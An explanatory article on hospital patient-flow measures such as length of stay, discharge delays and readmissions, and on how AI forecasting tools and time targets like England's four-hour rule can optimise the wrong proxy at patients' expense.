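# Patient-flow targets and AI: how optimising length of stay and discharge speed goes wrong, and how to tell

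## Patient flow, its measures and what AI does with them

Patient flow is the movement of patients from arrival at a hospital, through treatment, to discharge. Hospitals track it by how long people wait, how long they stay and how soon they leave, and governments and insurers judge hospitals on the same measures. Hospitals now use AI to forecast these measures and try to improve them. But the measures are proxies for what patients want, which is timely care that leaves them well, and a hospital can shorten waits and stays while care gets worse.

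The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examines patient flow in England in *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the fullest recent account of flow in one country.

### From the emergency department to home

A hypothetical patient, an 84-year-old woman with pneumonia, arrives at an emergency department (A&E in the NHS) at 2pm on a Monday. Staff register her, a nurse judges how urgent her case is, and a doctor examines her and orders tests. Most people go home after this. English departments had 28 million attendances in 2025-26, and the National Audit Office reports that 15% of attendances end in admission to hospital. The King's Fund's *Waiting times* gives a figure of 29% for 2024/25 at the major departments, which take most of the serious cases.

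Boarding is the time a patient spends in the emergency department waiting for a ward bed after doctors decide to admit them. A patient whom doctors decide to admit at six in the evening, and who lies on a trolley until a bed is free at three in the morning, has boarded for nine hours. In the first quarter of 2015, just under 1,000 patients in England waited more than 12 hours after a decision to admit. The King's Fund reports that more than 155,000 did in the same quarter of 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *61% of ED visits are emergent* cites research on American hospitals in which more than a quarter of admitted patients waited four hours or more for a bed even outside the peak months, and 35% did in winter.

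The Office for National Statistics found, in an analysis quoted by the National Audit Office, that people who spent 12 hours or more in an English emergency department were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who spent two hours. This association alone does not show how much of the difference is due to waiting and how much to the frailty of those who wait longest.

Occupancy is the share of a hospital's beds with a patient in them. *Bed Utilization Formulas* (2024), from Hawaii's health planning agency, SHPDA, gives the example of a hospital with 150 beds and 40,000 inpatient days in a year. It has about 110 patients on an average day, so its occupancy is 73%. In England, average occupancy rose from 87% in 2011-12 to 92% in 2025-26. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine considers 85% compatible with patient safety and short waits, while NHS England, which oversees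 the English health service, has treated 92% as the safer limit. At either level, a hospital needs some empty beds because patients do not arrive evenly and not every empty bed suits every patient.

On the ward, the antibiotics work, and by Friday her doctors judge her well enough to leave. But she now needs a carer twice a day, and the first visit anyone can arrange is on Tuesday, so she goes home then. Her length of stay, the time from admission to discharge, is seven days. The last four are a delayed discharge, a stay that continues after the patient is well enough to go. The cause may be inside the hospital, such as a late prescription or missing transport, or outside it, such as a shortage of social care or suitable housing.

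English hospitals record a "discharge ready date" for patients and count the days of delay from then. One of the averages in *Timeliness of acute hospital discharges for March 2026* leaves out everyone who went home on the day they were ready, so it is higher than an average over all patients would be. NHS England's *Integrated Performance Report* (2026) gives an average discharge delay of 0.92 days in March 2026, up from 0.85 a year before. A minority of patients account for this delay. In 2025-26, 14.2% of stays involved any delay, and 3.7% involved a delay of a week or more.

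Suppose the woman comes back ten days later, breathless again, and a ward admits her. This is a readmission, which means an inpatient admission within a set period after discharge, usually 30 days. Some patients return however good their care was, but a rise in readmissions may mean that a hospital is sending people home too soon or with too little support. That is why NHS England tracks readmissions on the same scorecard as discharge delays, and the US government fines hospitals that have too many.

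### Why managers prize a shorter stay

The reason is a piece of arithmetic known as Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof of it in 1961. For a hospital it reads:

beds in use = admissions per day × mean length of stay in days

With 100 admissions a day and a mean stay of five days, patients fill 500 beds. If the mean stay falls to four and a half days, they fill 450, which frees 50 beds without a new ward.

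*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because someone standing in a queue is also accumulating time in it. In a hospital, the common quantity is the bed day, one patient in one bed for one day. A year's total bed days divided by 365 gives the average number of beds in use, and the same total divided by the number of admissions gives the mean stay. Since both come from the same total, they can't move independently. Little also noted that if the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to have fewer items in a system is to shorten the time each one spends there. A hospital has little control over how many people fall ill, so length of stay is the part it can change.

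Newman (2016), in *Little's Law and you*, made the same case to hospital doctors. A doctor with 15 patients who stay six days each takes on 2.5 new patients a day. At that rate, if the mean stay drops to five days, the doctor will have 12.5 patients.

Managers in the English health service measure progress in the same terms. NHS England's *Productivity plan* includes emergency bed days and the length of emergency stays of a day or more among its indicators, in the same table as spending on agency staff. In April to November 2025, emergency bed days were down 1.8% from a year earlier and the length of these stays was down 1.2%.

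Over a longer span, though, emergency stays in England have grown. The average stay for emergency patients who spent more than a day in hospital rose from 7.3 days in 2019-20 to 8.1 days in 2025-26. NHS England counted 4,294,994 overnight emergency pathways in the year to February 2026. An extra 0.8 days for each, spread over 365 days, comes to about 9,400 beds. The same calculation with the roughly 4.8 million people who go from A&E to a ward each year gives some 10,500 beds, but that base is less suitable because it includes people who stayed a day or less, whom the average leaves out.

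Even 9,400 beds is probably an overestimate. At 8.1 days each, 4.3 million stays would fill around 95,000 beds. That is about as many as England has in use for emergencies and planned operations combined, since it has about 103,000 general and acute beds and 92% of them are occupied. The true figure is therefore likely to be some thousands lower. Freeing that many beds would still matter, because NHS England's analysts think that 115,000 to 120,000 beds might be enough to bring emergency waits back to standard, and shorter stays would close part of the gap between that and the current number.

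The average stay can lengthen without any particular patient staying longer. If hospitals treat simpler cases without admitting them, the patients left on the wards are sicker and the average rises. NHS England offers this as a partial explanation, but the National Audit Office found no data to show it. The pathway counts are consistent with it, as overnight emergency pathways have fallen by 3.3% since the year to February 2019 and short-stay ones have risen by 20.8%. Meanwhile, the average stay for all patients, planned and emergency together, fell from 5.3 days in 2011-12 to 4.7 in 2024-25. Because the average depends on which patients are counted, a length-of-stay target has to specify them.

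Staying in hospital longer than necessary also harms patients, who run higher risks of infection, delirium and deconditioning, the loss of strength and independence that comes with lying in bed. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave used 408,350 bed days, or 14.7% of all bed days, in hospitals with a major emergency department. This was an average of about 13,600 beds a night, and NHS England put the cost at £229 million for the month. The King's Fund's *Waiting to get in, waiting to get out* describes how patients wait in corridors for a bed while others who would rather be at home remain in the wards.

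The opposite danger is that a patient leaves too early and gets worse at home. Applying Little's law does not prevent this, and Little was clear that the law does not settle trade-offs for managers. Newman warned that shorter stays may increase readmissions, and that the calculation holds only if the faster pace does not overwhelm the nurses. Suppose that when the hospital with 100 admissions a day cuts its mean stay to four and a half days, ten more patients a day come back as a result, each for another four and a half days. The 110 daily admissions then fill 495 beds, five fewer than before the change. A manager who looked only at beds would call this a success, even though ten more people a day are returning to hospital because of it.

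### What the AI systems do

AI systems for patient flow differ mainly in how close their output comes to a particular patient.

Forecasting demand is the use of AI furthest from decisions about individual patients. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, a program updates the forecast of that day's demand at three every morning, and staff see the figures when they arrive (임, 2026, *새벽 3시 AI가 깨우는 삼성서울병원…데이터로 진료·수술 지연 '최소화'*). Where the forecast points to crowding, such as in the blood-test room or at the CT scanner, the hospital uses a simulation of itself to reallocate staff and space in advance. If the forecast is wrong, some staff spend the morning where they are not needed.

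Discharge prediction estimates when a particular patient will leave, or how likely she is to leave soon. GE HealthCare's CareIntellect for Operations, launched in September 2026, includes a model that estimates each patient's day of discharge and updates the estimate every hour as test results, notes and doctors' orders arrive. A second model forecasts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) names Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems as the first that will use the product, so there were no results from wards to report at launch.

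Some systems rank patients for attention, for instance by listing first those who could go home today if somebody chased a prescription. Others recommend a step, such as bringing a scan forward. CareIntellect does some of both by giving charge nurses and unit managers prioritised suggestions. A ranking can still do harm even though it makes no decisions, because staff hours are limited and helping patients at the top of the list leaves less time for those at the bottom.

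A system that acts would assign the bed, book the transport or rearrange the operating list without anyone's approval. The Seoul system supports decisions and CareIntellect offers guidance, so with both, a person still decides whether to act on the output. Without that person, any error in the objective would directly affect patients' care.

Some tools don't fit the scheme. Sentara, a health system in Virginia, uses software called Regard in all 12 of its hospitals to help doctors and case managers navigate patients' charts, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge timelines* (2026). This is different from predicting a discharge, but if such a tool failed to show that a patient fell last night, the patient might still go home a day early.

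### Proxies, targets and three ways to go wrong

Managing patient flow relies on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the outcome someone wants. The National Audit Office found that England has no specific measure of flow, and that NHS England concentrates on outputs such as how long people wait in A&E rather than on whether they get the right treatment at the right time. The Audit Office saw a risk that the national response "focuses on what is measurable and visible".

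A proxy can work well for years and then fail once someone's job depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. On a ward under no pressure to shorten stays, short stays tend to go with good care, because prompt tests and early planning produce both. When staff are under pressure to shorten stays, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may not be prompt tests.

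An objective is misspecified when its best score comes from something other than what its owner wants. Average length of stay, which is bed days divided by admissions, is a good example. A patient who needs eight days in hospital and gets them adds eight bed days and one admission. If the hospital instead sends him home after four days and readmits him the next week for another four, he adds eight bed days and two admissions. His average stay falls from eight days to four, but he has used the same number of bed days and had a worse experience.

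Gaming means improving the recorded measure without improving what it is meant to show. People often use the word for everything that goes wrong with targets, which conflates three problems that need different fixes.

In one, staff game a measure, which can happen without AI. Under a rule that patients must leave the emergency department within four hours, a nurse whose patient has been there for three hours and fifty minutes can wheel her into a side room that counts as a ward. This stops the clock without advancing her care. The hospital has to check its records against what happened to patients and ask what the nurse stood to lose if the patient stayed past four hours, because a better model would not help.

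In another case, nobody falsifies the records, but a model optimises the wrong quantity. Suppose a scheduling system's only goal is to free beds in the hospital with 100 admissions a day. Early discharge serves that goal until about 11 extra patients a day come back. A more capable system would only pursue the same goal more thoroughly.

The remaining case is harder to spot because the model is sound. Suppose it predicts that the woman with pneumonia will stay five days, the median for patients like her. Half of such patients stay longer, many for good reasons. If the hospital's management or an insurer makes the prediction a deadline and asks the ward to justify each day beyond it, that half will be counted as overdue. Part of the complaint against nH Predict, a tool that US insurers have used to estimate how long people need care after leaving hospital, is of this kind. Testing the model's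 accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the mistake was made by the people who treated an estimate of how long patients usually stay as a rule for how long they should stay.

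## Stating the objective: which days in hospital are worth cutting

The right day for the woman with pneumonia to go home depends on what another day in hospital would do for her and what it would take away from everyone else. A ward can't work that out just from how long patients like her usually stay. A hospital that wants software to help with the decision has to write down both effects before it picks a measure, because the software's calculations won't include anything the hospital leaves out.

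For a single patient, the hospital can state the goal as a cost to keep as low as possible:

cost of leaving on day d = (d × cost of a bed day) + (chance of death or return after leaving on day d × cost of one such event)

To fill in the terms, somebody has to make decisions that people would otherwise leave vague: which returns count, how long after discharge the hospital keeps counting, and how many bed days it would give up to prevent a death. A bed day costs money, and when patients are lying on trolleys in the emergency department, it also harms whoever would have had the bed. The patient's own wishes are not in the formula unless the hospital adds them, and some people would accept a higher risk to be at home while others are frightened to leave.

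### Recovery days and waiting days

A recovery day is one on which being in hospital makes the patient safer to send home. A waiting day is one on which she stays only because something hasn't happened yet. For example, she may be waiting for a scan, for someone to arrange a carer, or for the staff who organise discharges to return after the weekend. The woman with pneumonia had three recovery days and then four waiting days.

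Recovery days and waiting days affect the second half of the formula differently. Another recovery day lowers the chance of death or return to hospital, while another waiting day leaves it unchanged or raises it, because lying in a hospital bed carries risks. Average length of stay contains only the first half of the formula, so both kinds of day add the same amount to it.

Suppose a ward has to cut the average stay of its next 100 patients by half a day. It could get scans done sooner and save 50 patients a day of waiting, at no risk to anyone. Or it could send 50 patients home a day before they have recovered. Both options cut the average by half a day, but if leaving early raises the chance of death or readmission by five percentage points, two or three more of those 50 will die or be readmitted. Early discharge may well be the easier option, because a doctor can send a patient home on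 her own authority but cannot supply a carer.

Waiting days are safe to cut only if what the patient is waiting for comes sooner. Sending the woman home on Friday without a carer would also have removed four waiting days, but she might have fallen and spent the weekend on her kitchen floor. Some days combine waiting and recovery, since a patient can regain strength while she waits for a scan.

Long and Mathews (2018), in *The Boarding Patient*, separated the two kinds of time in intensive care. Their records for 2,557 patients at two American teaching hospitals included the moment when a doctor asked for each patient's transfer to an ordinary ward. They called the time before that request service time, and it averaged 3.3 days. The time after it, when the patient no longer needed intensive care but was still in the bed, averaged 15.1 hours, or about 16% of the stay.

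When the intensive care unit was full, service time did not change. Staff shortened the wait for a ward bed, and Long and Mathews found no increase in returns to intensive care, deaths in hospital or readmissions within 30 days. Full wards made the wait up to 67% longer. When the unit and the wards were both at their busiest, patients waited 22% longer than when both were quiet, so the shortage of ward beds outweighed staff's efforts to move people out.

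This is good news about how staff behave under pressure, but it comes from two hospitals and depends on doctors timing transfer requests honestly. If managers judged doctors on waiting time alone, a doctor could delay the request until a ward bed was free, and the records would show no wait. England's discharge-ready date has the same weakness. It also misses waits earlier in the stay, such as two days waiting for a scan that doctors need before deciding on treatment.

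### A worked discharge decision

An invented patient could leave on day 4, 5 or 6. Her chance of dying or coming back is 15% if she leaves on day 4, 10% on day 5 and 8% on day 6. The hospital counts one such event as equal to 40 bed days. That figure is an average over very different events. It would be right, for example, if 19 events in 20 were returns that each used 10 bed days and the other was a death that the hospital counted as 610.

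Staying from day 4 to day 5 uses one bed day and lowers her risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 bed days, so she should stay. Staying until day 6 uses another bed day but lowers her risk by only 2 points, which is worth 0.8 bed days, so she should go home on day 5.

| Day of discharge | Bed days used | Expected harm, in bed days | Total cost | Total cost if the formula counts 40% of the harm |
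|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

A hospital that looked only at length of stay would choose day 4, the shortest option. The last column is more worrying because the hospital has tried to account for harm and still chooses day 4. A hospital could easily count only 40% of the harm by accident, for example by tracking only the patients who return to its own wards within a month and missing those who die at home, go to another hospital or fall ill in week six. The fifth day then appears to be worth 0.8 bed days instead of 2.0.

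The number of bed days judged worth using to prevent one event can be approximate. Day 5 is the right discharge day for any figure between 20 and 50, so people who disagree about whether it should be 30 or 45 can still agree on when this patient should go home.

Crowding could justify a different answer. If the hospital is so full that a bed tonight is worth two and a half ordinary bed days, the bed is worth more than the 2.0 that a fifth day brings, and she should leave on day 4. But she would be taking a risk to benefit a patient in the emergency department. A hospital willing to ask this of patients should write it into the objective, with a limit, so that it does not happen unnoticed whenever the wards fill up.

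Judging each extra day separately works here because each one helps less than the one before. But some illnesses get more dangerous before they improve. If the fifth day cut the patient's risk by only 1 point and the sixth cut it by 7, the two days together would be worth 3.2 bed days and use two, so she should stay until day 6. A program that looked only one day ahead would value the fifth day at 0.4 bed days, less than the one it would use, and send her home on day 4.

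### What happened when hospitals shortened stays

In 1983 Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based on the average cost of treating the diagnosis. A longer stay had previously brought in more money, but now the hospital kept whatever it saved by sending the patient home sooner.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied the effects in a series of papers published in 1990. They compared about 14,000 Medicare patients treated before or after the change for one of five serious conditions, including pneumonia, heart attack and hip fracture. Stays became 24% shorter. Adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, the 30-day death rate fell from 16.5% to 15.4%, and the 180-day rate barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%. On those figures, patients were no worse off overall.

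But the same research found that, among patients who went home, the share who left unstable rose from 10% to 15%. Of all patients who left unstable, 16% died within 90 days, against 10% of those who left stable. Medicine was improving in these years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how many more lives the improvements would have saved if stays had not shortened. The studies do show why deaths in hospital are a poor measure of harm. The death rate in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, much further than the death rate within 30 days, as one would expect if some patients were dying elsewhere.

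Comparing patients who stayed long with patients who left early doesn't show whether longer stays help, because sicker people both stay longer and die more often. *Should Hospitals Keep Their Patients Longer?* (Bartel, Chan and Kim, 2019) avoids this problem by using the day patients arrived. American hospitals prefer to send people home before the weekend. Heart attack patients stay 5.3 days on average, so those who arrive on a Monday or Tuesday are due to leave at the weekend, and many go home on Friday instead. People don't choose the day of their heart attack, so the day of arrival can serve as an instrumental variable, which works like a lottery that gives some patients slightly shorter stays.

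Bartel and colleagues used data on 1.3 million weekday admissions from 2000 to 2011 to estimate that one more day in hospital lowers the chance of dying in the 30 days after discharge from 6.12% to 5.72%. Without their statistical correction, the same data showed an association between longer stays and more deaths. A program that learned from these records without a correction would get the direction of the effect wrong.

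The estimate is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. It loses statistical significance when the sample is limited to non-profit hospitals, or when it includes people who arrived at the weekend. A different version of the lottery, based on whether a patient's predicted discharge day is a Saturday, gives a drop in deaths from 9.96% to 5.45%, which is hard to believe for a single day. An earlier working paper by Bartel and colleagues put the reduction at up to 12.8% for pneumonia or heart attack, about twice the later figure of 6.5%. The direction is the same each time, but the size varies widely, which makes it hard to choose a number for an objective.

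Whether the extra day is justified depends heavily on how many bed days it is worth using to prevent a death. Bartel and colleagues identified about 3,905 patients a year who had probably left early because of the weekend, and calculated that one more day for each would save 26 lives, or one life per 150 bed days. At the worked example's flat value of 40 bed days, the hospital should discharge them on Friday. But that value suits a mixture of outcomes that are mostly returns to hospital, and these are all deaths. We can estimate a separate value for deaths from the study's average cost of a hospital day, its value for a month of life, and the 5.8 years that heart attack patients typically live once they have survived the first month. This gives about 600 bed days per death, so keeping the patients in is clearly right.

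The study cannot show why the day helps. The day may give the heart time to stabilise, or it may give nurses time to explain the medicines. If it is the nurses who need the time, more staff could finish explaining by Thursday, and the patient would have spent the supposed recovery day waiting.

Other studies have found no harm from shorter stays. Bartel and colleagues cite a study of US veterans' hospitals, where stays fell between 1997 and 2010 without a rise in deaths, and another of mothers and newborns, which found that a shorter stay after birth made no difference to deaths or readmissions.

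Intensive care is a more direct test, because staff in a full unit have to move somebody. *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2012) found that patients were likely to leave early when the unit was full, and that those who left early were more likely to need intensive care again. An early discharge frees a bed at once, but a patient who returns may occupy one for much longer than the time saved.

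*Outcomes among patients discharged from busy intensive care units* (2013), a much larger study of 200,730 adults in 155 American units, found very little of this. Going from the least to the most strained conditions shortened stays by 6.3 hours and raised the odds of a return within 72 hours by 1.0%, but did not raise the odds of dying.

The results may differ because staff were cutting different kinds of time. Patients in the hospitals that Long and Mathews studied waited 15.1 hours on average, so a unit like theirs could cut 6.3 hours of waiting without affecting anyone's treatment. Kc and Terwiesch measured the whole stay in days and could not tell how much of it was waiting. Another possible explanation is that they studied heart surgery patients, who may be more easily harmed by an early move. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would separate the two explanations.

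### Models that count the patient who comes back

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan the use of scarce resources, have tried to include readmissions in the objective from the start. *Optimizing Intensive Care Unit Discharge Decisions with Patient Readmissions* (Chan, Farias and colleagues, 2012) models a full intensive care unit that must discharge a patient to admit a new one. Its rule ranks current patients by how much an early discharge would add to their risk of readmission, and selects the patient with the lowest added risk.

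They calibrated the model on more than 5,000 real intensive care stays and found that the rule could get more patients through the unit with the same or lower mortality. They also proved that the burden of readmissions under the rule is at most 1 + p times the lowest achievable, where p measures how busy the unit is. If p were 0.9, the burden could be up to 1.9 times that minimum. This limit is reassuring, but a hospital would want to do much better than the worst case.

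*Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (2021) uses a Markov decision process to extend the decision for one patient beyond the next day. It sorts patients' records into a limited number of physical conditions, estimates how patients move between them, and works out for each condition whether keeping or discharging the patient has the lower expected cost over all the days that follow. It can therefore deal with a patient whose sixth day matters more than her fifth.

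The designers, however, have to decide how much weight to give each outcome. The method will find the best policy for the weights it is given, whether a death counts as much as 600 bed days or only 20. The researchers also rely on old records to estimate how the policy would have performed, and these estimates are weakest for the decisions where it departs most from what doctors used to do, which are the ones it would change most.

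On ordinary wards, *Timing It Right* (Shi and colleagues, 2021) weighs each patient's readmission risk against congestion to recommend how many patients to discharge each day, and which ones. In the worked example's terms, the price of a bed day rises as the ward fills, so the best day to discharge a patient may be the fifth in a quiet week but the fourth in a busy one.

All of these models improve on counting days, but a designer who borrows one should check what it leaves out. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so an objective that counts only readmissions would score her death as a success. Long and Mathews point out that the model of Chan and colleagues does not include patients who have finished intensive care and are waiting to leave. A hospital can free those patients' beds with the least harm, and a model without them can only choose among people who still need care.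 A model that only decides who leaves, and when, also cannot book a carer or open the scanner on a Sunday, so it can respond to crowding only by discharging patients.

### Rewarding one task out of two

A hospital with a good objective may still pay its staff according to a worse one. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, some easy to measure and some not. If the tasks compete for her effort, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to offer no reward for results.

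A small example shows the mechanism. A nurse divides her effort between speed, s, and careful preparation of patients for home, q. She earns a reward w for each unit of speed, and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of preparation. Her effort costs her ½s² + ½q² + ½sq. The last term means that the more she does of one task, the harder each extra bit of the other becomes. She does best for herself by choosing

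s = (w − 0.5) / 0.75 and q = (1 − 0.5w) / 0.75

With a reward of 1 for speed, she puts 0.67 into each of speed and preparation. At 1.5, speed doubles to 1.33 and preparation halves to 0.33. At 2, she stops preparing, although she cares about it as much as before. For a hospital that values both tasks, the best reward for speed is the value of speed minus half the value of preparation, which is zero if preparation is worth twice as much as speed.

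This model fits a hospital best when tasks compete, as when a nurse can spend the next half hour either booking transport or going through a patient's medicines. The model fits badly when the same work serves both goals, as when a prompt scan shortens the stay and gets the right treatment started. For such tasks, the last term in the cost changes sign, so a reward for speed also improves preparation. Rewards for cutting waiting days are therefore much safer than rewards for cutting days in general, provided the hospital can tell which days are spent waiting.

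The model also has one employee responding to one reward, whereas a discharge involves doctors, therapists, pharmacists and a council's social care team, most of whom won't receive the bonus. Many hospitals also measure some of the quality that is unmeasured in the example. Holmström and Milgrom's fuller version allows for imperfect measures and implies, roughly, that the noisier the measure of a task, the less a hospital should make pay depend on it.

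### When a proxy stays harmless and when it backfires

Software does not tire or divide its effort between tasks, so a different body of theory applies to it. Suppose a program generates thousands of possible discharge schedules, scores each by the bed days it saves and keeps only those that score above a threshold m. Raising m means optimising harder. The theory concerns how the real benefit of the surviving schedules changes as m rises.

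*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the score as the true benefit plus a discrepancy, and distinguishes four possible outcomes of raising the score. In the first, the score keeps tracking the benefit throughout. In the benign case, the score stops tracking the benefit, but the benefit still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the benefit stalls below its maximum. In the strong case, raising the score reduces the benefit to its minimum.

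Which of these happens depends largely on how common extreme values are. If the benefit and the discrepancy both follow the bell curve, so that extremes are very rare, the average benefit of the surviving schedules is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the benefit (how much it differs from one schedule to another), b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance, which is negative when schedules with inflated scores tend to be the harmful ones. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of benefit, so the proxy overstates the gain but using it makes nobody worse off.

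Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for cases where the benefit varies more than the discrepancy. When the discrepancy varies more, the same algebra shows that a higher score can mean less benefit. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, every extra point of score loses a quarter of a point of benefit. This could easily happen with discharge. If schedules save most of their bed days by sending sick people home early, the schedules with the most inflated scores are also the most harmful.

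In the other main example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values occur often enough to matter, and schedules with these values have low benefit. When the score threshold is very high, the program mostly finds schedules with a huge discrepancy. The average benefit shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, and in one setting of the example, doubling the threshold cuts the average benefit to a quarter.

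A hospital matches neither case exactly, because the results describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, and discharging a patient who was going to stay five days can never save more than five bed days. The harm has no such limit, since one death may outweigh hundreds of saved bed days. A schedule that saves one bed day and causes a death has a modest score but a large negative benefit, so the discrepancy is huge. The heavy-tailed example goes wrong because large discrepancies are linked to bad outcomes in this way, so a designer should not count on the benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi also assume that nobody is trying to game the measure, so their results apply to a program sorting through schedules but not to the nurse with the side room.

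Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that designers cannot work out in advance where a proxy will start to backfire. They argue that even a well-stated objective gets distorted, because the software learns from a limited sample and finds only an approximate solution. The software may also change the world its data describe. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise it.

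Discharge is an easier case, because the decision is narrow and most of the bad outcomes appear within weeks. In the worked example, the total cost is 9.2 for a six-day stay, 9.0 for five days and 10.0 for four. A hospital could find this low point by measuring the risk of discharge on each day.

But a randomised trial would need roughly 680 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop in risk from 15% to 10% between days 4 and 5. To detect the drop from 10% to 8% between days 5 and 6, it would need about 3,200 in each group. The benefit of another day is hardest to measure close to the turning point, where it is small, and few single wards could gather that many similar patients in a year. A cautious hospital can still set a firm limit by forbidding its software to recommend stays shorter than the shortest for which the hospital knows what happened to patients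 afterwards.

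## Choosing the form of a time target: lessons from the four-hour rule

A hospital that wants shorter waits has to choose how to measure them. It can count the patients who wait longer than a fixed limit, take the average wait, set several limits at once, or give more weight to the patients whom waiting harms most. The choice can change which patient is helped next, because staff or software will tend to follow the measure they are judged by. England's four-hour rule for emergency departments is a threshold target, so it counts only whether a patient left within the limit. England has had the rule for more than twenty years, and there is evidence that it saved lives and that records were falsified to meet it.

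### The rule and the pressure behind it

Under the rule, an emergency department has four hours from a patient's arrival to admit her, transfer her or send her home. The clock covers the whole visit, including tests and treatment. An early version applied to 90% of patients, according to the review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. The government raised the share to 98% in 2004 and lowered it to 95% in 2010. English departments last met the 95% target over a full year in 2013-14. The 95% standard remains in place, but NHS England has set easier interim targets since 2023. The National Audit Office lists these as 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and an average of 85% over 2028-29.

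*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011-12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week was also fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, while the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. The average department in the paper's data had about 1,300 visits a week, so 65 patients could overrun without a fine, but if 66 did, the hospital would owe $19,800. Interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals aimed for the highest share they could reach each day, even above 95%.

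Hospitals brought in software that tracked each patient's time, and most hired people to monitor it. On some systems the screen changed colour as a patient neared the limit. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues wrote that after three hours a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree", and that managers started to appear at about three and a half. These alerts depend only on time, so they draw as much attention to a patient with a sprained wrist as to one with a heart attack.

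### Fewer deaths among the patients it hurried

The rule's effect is hard to measure because it began everywhere in England at once and nobody had systematically collected waiting times before it. Gruber and colleagues instead studied when patients left, using 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. More than one patient in ten left in the last ten minutes before the limit, they write in a summary for the economics site VoxEU. A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end then as in any other ten-minute period, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018). Data from a major American hospital had no such spike.

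Bunching estimation uses a spike like this to work out what would have happened without the limit. Economists developed it to study how people arrange their incomes around tax thresholds. Gruber and colleagues counted departures in ten-minute intervals and assumed that the rule changed nothing for patients who left before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts for those patients and extended it across the gap. Actual departures rise above the curve just before four hours and fall below it afterwards. The researchers chose the end of the gap so that the surplus equalled the shortfall, since every extra patient in the spike must otherwise have left later.

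By this estimate, the rule shortened the average visit by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients who left within the gap. Patients who would have left after the limit without the rule, but left before it with the rule, went 59 minutes sooner. Across all patients, including the many who would have gone home quickly anyway, the average visit was 7 minutes shorter.

Estimating the rule's effect on deaths takes a further step, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them forward raises the death rate among patients who leave just before four hours, even if the move does them neither good nor harm. Suppose that 15,000 patients would have left in the hour before the limit anyway, with a 2% chance of dying within 30 days. The rule brings forward another 5,000 who would have left later, with a 4% chance. If leaving sooner makes no difference, 300 of the first group and 200 of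 the second will die, for a total of 500. If only 430 die, the rule has cut deaths among these patients by 14%.

The numbers in that example are invented, but 14% is the reduction in deaths within a month that Gruber and colleagues found among affected patients, equal to 0.4 percentage points. After a year the reduction was smaller, at 3.1%, mostly because many more patients had died by then, and the number of lives saved fell only slightly.

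The rule also distorted medical decisions, much as its critics had feared. It raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, and about three-quarters of the extra patients admitted would otherwise have gone home. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in inpatient procedures or days in hospital, so hospitals probably admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the four-hour target. Doctors ordered 4.6% more tests, perhaps because a scan gives an answer faster than watching the patient for two hours. Government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%. If each patient saved lived only one extra year and incurred no later costs, each year of life gained cost $43,000.

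Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the peer-reviewed journal version, gives the same 21 minutes and 14%. The figures here for admissions, tests and payments are from the 2019 version.

The four-hour rule led to needless admissions but also saved lives, and two comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, were responsible. Across 36 types of diagnosis, the rule shortened waits most for patients with the most serious conditions. Deaths also fell most in these groups, although their admissions rose no more than other patients'. On days when the wards were crowded, the rule produced far fewer extra admissions, but it shortened waits about as much as usual and deaths fell just as much.

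This fits the distinction between waiting and recovery. An emergency department does the first tests and gets patients to the right specialist, so a sick patient still there in the fifth hour is often waiting for her main treatment to begin. The rule mostly reduced this waiting, and doctors gave no fewer treatments in the department than before. A limit on how long patients spend recovering on a ward would not necessarily have the same result.

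### How secure the estimate is

The finding on deaths depends on what Gruber and colleagues call the no-selection assumption, that the patients whom staff hurried out before four hours resemble those who would have stayed just as long but whom staff did not hurry. In the worked example, the 4% risk for the 5,000 patients comes from people who still stayed past four hours. If staff had picked out healthier patients, with a true risk of 2.6%, we should expect 430 deaths even with no lives saved.

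The researchers tested the assumption using facts about patients that no target can change. If staff had favoured the young, the patients who left just before four hours would be younger than the calculation predicts. Their ages matched the prediction, as did the share who had come by ambulance. These patients had slightly worse records of past illness, by 4%, but that would make the rule look less beneficial than it was. A small mismatch on sex made little difference to the results.

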